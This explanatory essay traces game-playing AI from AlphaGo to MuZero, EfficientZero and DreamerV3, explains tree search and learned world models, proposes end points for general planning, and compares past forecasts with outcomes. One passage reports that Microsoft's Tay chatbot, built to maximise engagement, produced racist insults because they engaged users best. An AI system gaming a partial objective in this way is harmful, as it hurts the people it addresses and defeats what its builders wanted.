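# How long it will take to get from game-playing AI to general-purpose planning

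## How game-playing programs plan, and what general planning adds

In artificial intelligence research, planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out beforehand what they would lead to. Computers have long done this well in board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the East Asian board game Go. Both programs worked inside a game whose rules, moves and score their designers could write down. General-purpose planning is the same ability in places where nobody can do that, such as a software project, a laboratory or a business. People disagree about whether machine learning systems (programs that improve through data or practice instead of following hand-written instructions) will achieve this in years or in decades.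 They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the dispute comes from using "planning" to mean different things. AlphaGo is a useful example for defining the word because researchers know every part of how it planned.

A planning problem consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, a rule for what follows from an action, and a goal. Plaat (2026) writes this as a Markov decision process in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. The rule becomes a probability, P(s′ | s, a), that action a in state s leads to state s′. The goal becomes a reward R, a number that the system collects along the way or at the end, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Go is one of the simplest problems to describe this way. A state is a board position, an action places a stone, each move leads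 to one new position with probability 1, and the only reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game. A late win is as good as an early one, so γ is 1.

A policy, written π, is a function that says which action to take in each state (or how likely each action should be). Once a policy is fixed, every state has a value:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

In words, the value of a state is the reward from the next action plus the average value of the states that action can lead to. This suggests that a program could find the right move in every position of a game by starting from finished games, whose results are certain, and working backwards. At each step it would choose the best option on its own turns and assume the opponent chooses the option that is worst for it.

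In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) calls scale the only technical problem with Go, pointing out that a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each. That makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions, compared with perhaps 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A program therefore has to search, meaning that it compares possible futures step by step before acting, while examining only a tiny fraction of them. AlphaGo cut the tree down by considering few moves at each position and looking only some way ahead.

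### AlphaGo, step by step

The program needed a policy to decide which moves to examine. DeepMind's team trained a 13-layer neural network on 28 million positions from games between strong human players to predict the move played in each. After three weeks of training, it predicted the move correctly in 57% of positions it had not seen, according to Plaat. Go positions often have several good moves, so the network could miss the human's move and still choose a good one. Playing without looking ahead, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that did search.

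The next step was self-play, which means training a program on games against itself. A copy of the network played randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves somewhat more likely and the loser's somewhat less likely. One day of training on 10,000 batches of 128 games raised the score against Pachi from 11% to 85%, still with no search.

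To avoid playing every imagined line out to the end, AlphaGo also needed a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given position. The improved policy played another 30 million games against itself. The team took one position from each game and trained a second network to predict who had won. They used only one because neighbouring positions look nearly alike and share the same result, so a network trained on all of them can memorise games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Dean notes that this step involved a compromise, because the ideal value function would give the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, and nobody has data on that. The network instead learned the chance that AlphaGo's own policy would win against itself, which turned out to be close enough.

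Monte Carlo tree search joins these parts. The method was ten years old by 2016, and Pachi already used it. The program grows a tree of imagined positions from the current one. Each branch is a move from one position, and the program stores three numbers for it. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) lists these as Q, the average value of the results found so far beyond that move; N, the number of times the search has taken it; and P, the prior probability that the policy gave the move before any searching.

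Each round of the search starts from the real position and follows the highest-scoring branch at each point until it reaches a position at the tree's edge. The program adds that position's moves to the tree, with priors from the policy, and then evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v, and a much cruder policy plays the game out to the finish to give a result, z. This second policy predicts human moves correctly only 24% of the time but runs 1,500 times faster. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives AlphaGo's formula for combining the two, (1 − λ)·v + λ·z. With λ at 0.5, they counted equally. Finally, the program passes the combined value back up the path, adding one to every N and adjusting every Q. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) explains that tree search passes up an average over everything examined below, whereas older chess programs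 passed up the single best line of play. Because the search visits the strongest replies most often, the average moves towards the result that good play would give.

Everything hangs on the score that picks the branch. In the form that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) writes out, it is

score = Q + c · P · √N(total) / (1 + N(move))

where N(total) counts visits to all the moves from that position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. Take a position with 16 visits so far, three candidate moves and c = 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so:

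| Move | Average Q | Prior P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 × 4/13 = 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 × 4/4 = 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.60 |

The program examines B next, although A has the better average. It has examined A twelve times, so its estimate of A's value is fairly reliable, but it has examined B only three times, and the policy rated B nearly as highly. If B keeps returning 0.50, it gets five more visits before its bonus shrinks enough for A to score highest again. If B instead returns 0.10 twice, its average drops to 0.34 and the search returns to A immediately. A larger c spreads the search across more moves. AlphaGo used c = 5, which was high for a Go program and, with the same figures, would put even C ahead of A.

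When time runs out, the program uses the visit counts to choose a move. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes how AlphaZero, a descendant of AlphaGo, turns each move's share of the visits into its new probability. In the example, if the search stopped there, A would have 75%, B 19% and C 6%. These probabilities are a better policy than the network's priors.

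Oddly, the team took the priors for the search from the weaker of its two policies, the one that imitated humans, rather than the much stronger one trained by self-play. Plaat reports the team's guess that the stronger network had narrowed onto a single move while the weaker one offered a wider range of candidates, but he adds that nobody fully understands why it worked this way. If the guess is right, a good planner needs varied suggestions more than confident ones.

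AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. The imitation policy gave AlphaGo's most famous move, number 37 in the second game, a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The selection rule can still lead a search to such a move. With c = 5, an unvisited move with that prior has a bonus of 0.0005 × √N(total), which is a negligible 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position but 0.5 after a million. Given enough visits, the search tries even moves that no human example supports, and it visits them more often if the results are good. Lee's only win came in the fourth game, with move 78, which commentators still consider brilliant.

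The clearest measure of how much strength came from search and how much from the networks comes from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, which learned without human games. Its network played well without search, but was about 2,000 points weaker than the full program on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Taken at face value, a gap of 2,000 points means that the weaker side should expect about one win in 100,000 games.

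### What a game supplies, and what moving an office lacks

Each stage of this procedure depends on something that Go already provides. Because the rules are exact, every simulated position is correct. The list of legal moves is short enough for the policy to assign each one a probability, and simulating a move takes very little computation. Every game ends with an unambiguous score, and the program can play unlimited practice games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, with 1,600 rounds of search per move. At 150 moves a game, that comes to about a trillion simulated positions.

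"Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Comparing them with moving a firm of sixty people across town, a job thousands of office managers have done with no special training, shows how unusual they are.

Some rules exist, such as the dates in the lease and the legal limit on how many people may sit on a floor. But no rule specifies what will happen if the manager tells the staff in March instead of May, or chooses the cheaper removal firm. There is also no list of legal moves. The manager can ask the landlord for two more weeks, send the sales team home for a few days, split the move in two, or persuade the directors to call it off. Good managers are often valuable because they think of an option nobody had listed.

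The missing simulator may be the most serious gap. A spreadsheet can simulate the budget, but nothing simulates how the landlord will act. A system can learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action, and use it where a game program uses the rules. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, did this for board games and Atari video games. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in the same Quanta Magazine article that a learned, estimated model is hugely different from a perfect one, especially where reality is complex. Errors add up, since a predictor that is right 95% of the time at each step is right through all ten steps only 60% of the time. Search makes this worse, because a program that searches for the plan with the best predicted result will tend to find plans that its predictor overrates.

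Scoring the plans is a separate problem. The firm wants the move to be cheap and quick and wants nobody to resign over it, but it has never said how much of one it would give up for another. Writing down only part of what one wants can be worse than writing down nothing. Microsoft built its 2016 chatbot Tay to engage people, and according to Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do it. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day. Similarly, a program that planned the office move by scoring cost alone would presumably choose a cheap building even if its lifts were broken.

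An office move ends, in a sense, when the removal vans leave, but telephone faults turn up for weeks afterwards, and it may take a year to find out whether the new site suits the firm. A firm also gets almost no practice, since it moves perhaps once in ten years. Other firms' records show how their choices turned out, but not how the alternatives would have.

The feedback is rare and also carries little information. The notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, in which Jang rebuilds AlphaGo with modern tools, compare AlphaGo with a language model trained by simple trial and error. AlphaGo's search produces an improved choice at every move, and the network can learn from each one. The language model gets only one result at the end, and its training has to determine which of 100,000 or more tokens (the word fragments it writes) were responsible. An office manager who hears in December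 that the move went badly has a similar problem working out which of several hundred decisions were to blame.

Planning theorists noticed most of this long before game-playing programs were a concern. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described what they called wicked problems. The properties that FoAM lists from their paper are almost the opposite of Go's: no definitive statement of the problem, no stopping rule, no immediate test of a solution, no fixed set of permitted operations, and no chance to learn by trial and error because every attempt counts. Rittel and Webber had social policy in mind, such as housing and crime. An office move is milder because it has a budget and a date, but it is still a good deal closer to a wicked problem than to Go.

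Hidden information is probably a less important difference between games and life than people often claim. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, yet in January 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals at a two-player form of the game. Apart from the hidden cards, poker is as well defined as Go. The deck is known, the betting rules are exact, and a program can deal itself any number of hands. In an office move, by contrast, nobody has a list of the things that might be hidden.

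Parts of the office move become games once somebody writes them down. Sixty people can take sixty desks in about 10^82 ways, but if each person has rated every desk, ordinary optimisation software will find the best arrangement in seconds. The planner's work is to find out what people want, and to notice that seating matters more this year because two departments have merged. Much of the difference between general planning and game-playing is that somebody has to turn the situation into a problem before any search can start, whereas the rules of Go already define the problem.

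Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, gives a small example of that conversion. If the fire alarm goes off, a person thinks "door, hallway, stairs", whereas a robot that plans as AlphaZero does would first consider whether to step with its left foot or its right. Stein and his colleagues put a simulated robot in a university building it had never seen and gave it a goal 100 metres away. A robot that treats unexplored space as empty keeps entering offices that turn out to be dead ends. Their robot treated each boundary between explored and unexplored space as a single action with two possible outcomes, reaching the goal or having to try elsewhere. It learned from experience how likely each kind of boundary was to lead to the goal, searched over those actions with a tree search much like AlphaZero's, and reached the goal far sooner. But people had chosen the abstraction,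 and Stein acknowledged that it would be useless to a robot told to wash the dishes.

### Engineering obstacles and conceptual ones

Stein concluded that more computing power alone would not make AlphaZero work in the real world, and that computers would need a different way of representing the world. In effect, he was calling the obstacle conceptual, meaning that overcoming it takes a method nobody has yet. An engineering obstacle can be removed with known methods, given more computing power, data or practice environments, or more work on fitting parts together. The distinction matters for predicting dates because we can roughly estimate the cost and duration of engineering work, but not of finding a new method, which could take a month or thirty years.

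Go shows how hard it is to distinguish an engineering problem from one that needs a new idea. Plaat, who wrote game programs through most of the period, found in AlphaGo "no magic bullet", only existing techniques that the team refined and got to work together. Dean reaches the same conclusion. On that account, Go was an engineering problem, and people who said it needed a deep new insight into intuition were wrong. Yet Plaat also counts two changes of paradigm before AlphaGo's success. Until 2006, everyone he knew had grown up with the principle that a program must examine every move, since a harmless-looking one may conceal a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search abandoned that principle. It sampled moves partly at random, skipped most of them, and played much better Go. Putting more resources into the old method in 2000 could not have produced that result.

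The other change, which Plaat dates to 2013, is harder to classify. Researchers had tried neural networks on Go in the 1990s. NeuroGo, a 1996 program, did no better than its hand-written rivals, and researchers generally thought networks were too slow and too inaccurate for games. Plaat attributes the later change largely to graphics chips becoming fast enough. So the obstacle, which had looked conceptual to nearly everyone in the field, was in good part a lack of fast hardware.

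Go was mostly an engineering problem by 2014, but it had not been one in 2000. Whether an obstacle is "just engineering" depends on the date, and it is hard to judge without hindsight. People declare that a new idea is needed when more of the same would do, or assume that a method will keep improving when it is about to stall. It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who calls an obstacle "just engineering" to name the method, what there should be more of, and a smaller case where having more of it already helped. Go would have passed this test shortly before AlphaGo. Tree search grew stronger with more computing time, and a network that Clark and Storkey had trained on professional games, without self-play, beat GNU Go, a well-known hand-written program.

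Stein's obstacle would have failed the same test in 2018, because he had a method for one task, finding a way through a building, and said that nobody knew where good abstractions come from in general. Language models have since helped somewhat. A model trained on enough text will break an office move into steps that sound sensible, but finding out whether those steps work takes testing.

### Three end points

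Suppose a forecaster says that AI will plan as well as people by 2032. In 2032 a system runs month-long software projects, finishes six in ten of them, costs more than the engineers would have, and has never organised anything involving a removal van. The forecaster can claim a success and the critics can claim a failure, and no fact about the system will settle it. An estimate without an end point cannot turn out wrong, which also means that nobody can learn anything from it, or compare it with another estimate that had a different finishing line in mind. (Published forecast questions differ in just this way, often by more than their titles suggest.)

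A usable end point for this forecast needs a success rate, because saying that a system "can do" long projects could mean that it finishes a third of them or most of them. Small changes in the reliability of each step can make that difference. If a project has 100 necessary steps and no mistake can be corrected, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its projects. To finish 80%, it needs to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. Some mistakes in real projects can be corrected, so actual completion rates would be higher for the same reliability per step.

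It also needs a cost limit. Without one, Go would have counted as solved before anyone wrote a decent program for it, because working backwards through the whole game tree gives perfect play with unlimited time and hardware. AlphaGo's strength also depended partly on its budget. Plaat reports that running it on a cluster, which at its largest had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, added around 200 Elo points. A system that plans superbly but costs fifty times a manager's salary would be interesting research, but general-purpose planning would not yet have arrived in the sense that most people asking the question care about.

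Three end points cover most of what people mean by general-purpose planning. The percentages below could reasonably be set differently, as long as they are set before the results come in.

The first end point is a system that can solve any fully stated problem that existing methods can solve. A fully stated problem specifies the starting situation, the permitted actions with their exact effects, and the goal. The end point is limited to what existing methods can solve because some formal problems cannot be solved by any method. The system must produce a valid plan for 95% of new problems, in subject areas it did not train on, for no more than a specialist would charge to solve them with existing software. It may not pass the problem to a classical planner (a program that solves formally stated planning problems by search, with no learning from text), because the test would then measure the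 planner. The system still gets most of what a game supplies, but not the millions of practice games.

The second is carrying out computer-based projects that would take a skilled person weeks or more, such as moving a company's accounts onto new software. The goal is stated in ordinary language, there is no fixed list of possible actions, and some consequences show up late. But because all the work happens on a computer, a system can often try a step, look at the result and undo it. To meet the bar, a system must complete 80% of projects without human help, to a standard that passes the checks a person's work would face, and for no more than that person's pay. The cost includes failed attempts, so if a fifth of attempts fail, each success costs a quarter more than a single attempt.

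The third is planning open-ended projects in the physical and social world, such as the office move. The system needs no body, since it may hire people and instruct them, as a manager does. But it cannot rehearse the project, or take back a letter it has sent to the landlord. To reach this end point, it must meet the date, budget and requirements agreed with the client at the start in 80% of projects (or as many as experienced managers achieve, if that is lower), for no more than a manager's fee. It must also find out from the client what those requirements are. A system that plans perfectly, but only once somebody else has worked out what the firm wants, has reached the first end point and perhaps the second, but not the third.

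## How long earlier obstacles took to remove, and what had been forecast

AlphaGo was far from all three end points, but researchers have since covered some of the distance. The 2016 version needed millions of human moves to imitate, exact rules, a full view of the board, an opponent that took turns, and far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. Between 2017 and 2023, later programs dropped each of these requirements in at least one game. Their publication dates show how long each obstacle lasted, and in several cases someone had forecast how long it would last.

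Each obstacle's removal is dated below to the first published system that played without that limitation at about the level of strong humans or of the best earlier program. First attempts are not used because a strong result can come decades later. Each date applies only to the games that the system played.

### Human examples, and a new program for every game

DeepMind first removed the need for human games. In October 2017, nineteen months after the match with Lee Sedol, it announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and the rules of Go. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search instead of human examples. Training brought the network's suggested moves closer to the share of visits the search gave each move, and its value estimate closer to the result of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which in turn gave the network better examples to learn from.

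*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that this loop reached superhuman play within a couple of days. The resulting program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Google DeepMind (2017) put AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating above 5,000 after a longer run of 40 days, compared with about 3,700 for the version that beat Lee and about 1,900 for Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo.

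AlphaGo Zero could play only Go. Seven weeks after it was published, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Earlier chess programs contained decades of hand-tuned chess knowledge that was useless for anything else. AlphaZero needed only the rules of each game, so DeepMind no longer had to write a new program for each one. It still had to train a separate network from scratch for each game, and the network that played chess could not play Go.

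AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which calculated that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play as many. DeepMind generated the games in days on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks.

### MuZero, which learned the rules it needed

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to determine the position that followed each move, which moves were legal, and when the game was over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues replaced all three uses with a learned world model in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Their program, MuZero, uses three neural networks that are trained together.

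The representation function, h, turns what the program has observed into a hidden state, a block of numbers with no fixed meaning:

s⁰ = h(past observations)

The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and an imagined action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. With k counting the imagined steps, this is:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network did for real positions:

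pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Suppose MuZero is playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The function h turns the last 32 screens and actions into a hidden state. To evaluate a move left, the program passes the hidden state and the action "left" to g, which might return ten points and a new hidden state. Then f estimates how good that situation is and which action looks promising next. The tree search works much as it did in AlphaGo, except that the tree holds hidden states instead of board positions and the averages include any rewards collected on the way. MuZero runs 50 rounds of search per decision in Atari games and 800 in board games.

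Training uses recorded play. The procedure picks a moment from an old game, encodes it with h, and feeds g the five actions that the program really took next. After each step it compares three predictions with the record:

- the reward, with the points that the game actually paid;
- the policy, with the visit shares of the search that the program ran at that moment;
- the value, with how things turned out. In board games this is the final result. In Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of everything after them.

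The training adjusts all three networks to reduce the total error:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over k = 0 to 5

(A further small term discourages large weights.) No part of this sum measures how well the model could redraw the screen, so MuZero does not have to learn to do so. If two screens differ only in the colour of a wall, and the same actions earn the same rewards from both, the model can give them the same hidden state without penalty. If a ghost is one step nearer in one screen than in the other, the values differ and training pushes the hidden states apart. A sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real game, a requirement Schrittwieser and colleagues call value equivalence.

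Thirty-two colour screens of 96 by 96 pixels hold about 885,000 numbers, whereas MuZero's hidden state for Atari holds 9,216. Many earlier world models were built to predict every pixel. As a result, long searches took too much computation, and most of the model's capacity went to details that did not affect play.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go without knowing the rules in advance. Even when given ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training, it kept pace with a search that used the real rules. Contrary to Bengio's warning about learned models, the errors evidently did not pile up enough to matter in Go. On Atari, MuZero set a record across the standard set of 57 games, but more searching barely improved its play, and the gains stopped at around 100 rounds per decision. It also played well from its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned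 model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. If so, search with a learned model paid off most in the game whose real rules were exact, which is discouraging for using it on tasks without exact rules, such as planning an office move.

For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 TPUs to play and 16 to train. An Atari game took only 40 TPUs and twelve hours, but in that time the program played through 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play.

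MuZero scored below the human testers in six of the 57 games. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, while the testers averaged 4,753. Players of that game score nothing until they get past several hazards and reach a key, so a program that never reaches the key by accident has no reward to learn from. MuZero also discounted future rewards steeply. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.997, a reward 1,000 decisions away, or a little over a minute of play, counted for 5% of its value. The dynamics function predicted a single outcome for each action, so it could not represent chance, and the team did not attempt games with hidden information, such as poker.

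In 2022, DeepMind put MuZero to practical use on VP9, a video compression format that YouTube uses (work cited in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024). MuZero chose how finely to encode each frame to keep the picture as good as possible within a file size limit, and DeepMind reported a saving of about 4% in data. Video compression is much like a game, because a program can compress the same clip a thousand times and measure each result exactly. Removing the need for known rules opened up problems like this one, where a computer could still run the practice attempts and score them.

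### Hidden information and continuous play

Unlike in Go, where players see the whole board and take turns, each side in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II sees only the ground near its own units, and everybody acts at once. In 2019, programs reached the top level in Dota 2 and came close to it in StarCraft II.

OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, controlled a team of five heroes trying to destroy the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) counts about 20,000 decisions in a game, compared with 150 in Go, and between 8,000 and 80,000 options at each decision. On 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, it won 99.0%.

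Training ran for ten months and took about 770 petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for 770 days. Updating the network alone occupied up to 1,536 GPUs. The game's publisher kept changing the rules during those months, so the team transferred the trained network into a modified one more than twenty times and trained it further.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without some items that let a player control several units. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items. The program received the state of the game as a table of numbers instead of a picture. Staff who knew the game chose things that would earn it extra points along the way, such as gathering resources. Twenty-nine teams beat it, for a total of 42 losses.

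DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league of StarCraft II in October 2019, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked human players. Each of its agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs. AlphaStar began by imitating nearly a million recorded human games. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human examples two years earlier, but DeepMind needed them again for StarCraft II, a harder game.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also did no search. A trained policy reacted to each situation several times a second, with a memory of what it had seen. Any foresight they had was inside the network, where it is hard to tell planning from learned habit. So they are good evidence that machines can play well despite hidden information, but weaker evidence about planning in the sense of working out consequences beforehand.

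### Practice on a human scale

Ye and colleagues modified MuZero to learn from less practice and called the result EfficientZero. They allowed it 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. The human testers had also had two hours to practice each game. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a tester's score, MuZero reached a median of 23% under this limit and EfficientZero reached 109%. EfficientZero beat the testers in 14 of the 26 games.

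EfficientZero's most important change was to compare, after each imagined step, the hidden state that g predicted with the one that h produces from the screen that really came next. Each step of play therefore gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from, whereas MuZero had only the reward, the value and the policy. Without this comparison, the median fell to 34%. It seems that a model can do without this information from the screen when it has years of play to learn from, but not when it has only two hours.

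A second change was to predict the total reward over the next few steps instead of the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame at which the point will be lost. Without this change, the median fell to 55%.

EfficientZero did badly in games that require long sequences of steps. It scored 97 in Private Eye, where the human testers averaged 69,571, and 1,100 in Seaquest, where they averaged 42,055. The testers had a lifetime of experience with keys, ladders and enemies before their two hours of play, so the comparison favors them more than it appears to.

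In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested their program, DreamerV3, on a longer chain of tasks in the building game Minecraft. To collect a diamond, a player must obtain twelve items in order, from wood to an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond, in a landscape that is different every time. DreamerV3 learns a world model that has to reconstruct the screen. It then trains its policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps inside that model, using a value function to estimate the rewards that would come later. When it acts in the game, it follows the policy without looking ahead.

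Dreamer learned to find diamonds with no human examples, in nine days on one GPU. An earlier program, VPT, had started from human recordings and used 720 GPUs for nine days. Dreamer's 100 million steps come to about 58 days of continuous play, while experienced players need only 20 minutes for the task. The same settings worked on more than 150 other tasks, with fresh training for each. However, the team changed how blocks break, because a program that picks its actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long. Every trained copy found a diamond at some point, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally, possibly because its memory is too short.

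Even 58 days of practice is too much for many real tasks, since a robot can break things while it learns. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) therefore gives its agent, Dreamer 4, the diamond task with no practice in the game. The agent has to learn from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, so doing without practice means relying on human examples again.

### Forecasts beside outcomes

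Experts had mostly expected the Go result to take much longer. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took only nineteen. In an interview published in May 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a program would need "maybe ten years" to beat a top player without a handicap, though he added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, seventeen months later and Lee five months after that. "It happened faster than I thought," Coulom said afterwards, in an interview that Guess quotes. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, people had thought even a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

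In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted that computers would beat the best human Go players in about ten years, and it took nine. But anyone who judged the forecast by its reasoning should have rejected it, because Hsu wrongly expected the win to come from the exhaustive kind of search that Deep Blue used, and he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part.

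Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, provide more systematic evidence than these individual remarks. In May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee, they surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked a random group of at least 24 respondents about each of 32 milestones, three of which correspond closely to the obstacles above.

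The StarCraft II milestone was to beat the best human players at least half the time, and the median forecast was 6 years, or mid-2022. AlphaStar came close in October 2019. It was better than nearly every human player, but DeepMind did not stage a formal match with the reigning champion, so whether the milestone was met early depends on how strictly one reads it.

To succeed at Go with human-scale practice, a program must beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. The survey estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000. The median forecast for this task was 17.6 years, or about the start of 2034. Nine years after AlphaGo Zero, no published program seems to have done it.

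One milestone requires a system to play an unfamiliar computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play, though it may practise on other games first. The median forecast was 12.4 years, or late 2028, which has not yet arrived. This milestone is the closest to general planning because the system has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. Direct tests would show whether present systems already meet it.

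Respondents to the same survey expected a program to beat professional testers at every Atari game by early 2025, and DeepMind's Agent57 did so across the standard 57 in March 2020, including Montezuma's Revenge. They also expected programs to beat novices at half of Atari games after twenty minutes' practice by about the start of 2023. EfficientZero beat testers who were not novices at 14 of 26 games, just over half, but with six times as much practice. The largest error so far concerns the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. The median forecast for matching its best entrants was 33.8 years, or 2050. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent contest for school students.

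Progress on Atari made it reasonable to expect human-scale Go sooner than the survey did. DQN, the DeepMind program that made Atari popular as a test in 2015, used 500 times as much play as EfficientZero did in 2021 for a similar score, so the practice needed halved about every nine months. AlphaZero's 21 million games would have to shrink by a factor of 420 to reach 50,000, which at the Atari rate would have taken until mid-2024. That this didn't happen may be weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Once programs were far stronger than any human, making one that learned from fewer games brought little prestige, and few people tried.

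When some of the same respondents were surveyed again in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they had moved several of their near-term dates earlier. The paper interprets this as growing optimism, which it was, but the respondents also seem to have been correcting forecasts that had been too late.

### Chess and self-driving cars, which ran late

Forecasters have also been too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. Machines still cannot do this, though his deadline passed in 1985.

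Chess shows that a problem can have all the advantages of a game, including a clear definition, and still take a long time to solve. Simon was broadly right that a program could play well by searching ahead selectively, and that nothing mysterious stood in the way, but he badly underestimated how much computing it would take. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer could in 1957 or 1967.

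Self-driving cars are a better comparison for planning outside games. In November 2007, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race on a closed air base in California, where driverless cars had to follow traffic rules among other moving cars for about 60 miles. Six teams finished. Google started its own project in 2009, and in September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a paid public service with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It expanded to large areas of San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. It therefore took thirteen years to get from a convincing demonstration to a service in one favourable place, and wide use is taking considerably longer.

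The reason is mostly reliability. A demonstration has to work only once, but a car company has to show that its cars are at least as safe as American drivers, who have roughly one fatal accident every 80 million miles. That includes situations that come up once in a million miles, which the company cannot practise freely on real streets. Simulators help, but somebody has to think of each situation first or wait for it to happen.

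General planning has the same shortage of practice but a lower standard of safety, since the end points above require success in only 80% of projects. A planner could fail at one office move in five and still meet that standard, so it would not need thirteen years of near-misses to prove itself. Thirteen years is therefore probably a little long for computer-based projects, where a system can often undo its mistakes. It seems a fairer guide for plans that involve people, money and correspondence, where mistakes are harder to undo.

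### How far these dates can be trusted

In the table, "year named" is the year somebody set the problem as a public challenge, made a forecast about it, or published an early attempt to solve it. Several rows could reasonably have a different year.

| Obstacle | Year named | Year removed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1957 | 1997 | 1967 (Simon) |
| Doing any work a person can do | 1965 | Not yet | 1985 (Simon) |
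| Beating top Go players without a handicap | 1997 | 2016 | About 2097 (Hut, 1997); 2017 (Hsu, 2007); 2024 (Coulom, 2014) |
| Human example games, in Go | 2016 | 2017 | None |
| A separate algorithm for each board game | 2005 | 2017 | None |
| Known rules, in board games and Atari | 1991 | 2019 | None |
| Hidden information and continuous play | 2010 | 2019, with restrictions | Mid-2022, for StarCraft II |
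| Beating testers at all Atari games | 2013 | 2020 | Early 2025 |
| Minecraft diamonds without human examples | 2019 | 2023, with altered controls | None |
| Half of Atari games on 20 minutes' practice | 2016 | Not shown; two hours in 2021 | Early 2023 |
| An unfamiliar game after ten minutes | 2016 | Open | Late 2028 |
| Go on a human number of games | 2016 | Not shown | Early 2034 |
| Driverless cars for paying passengers | 2007 | 2020, in one area | 2017 (Brin, 2012) |

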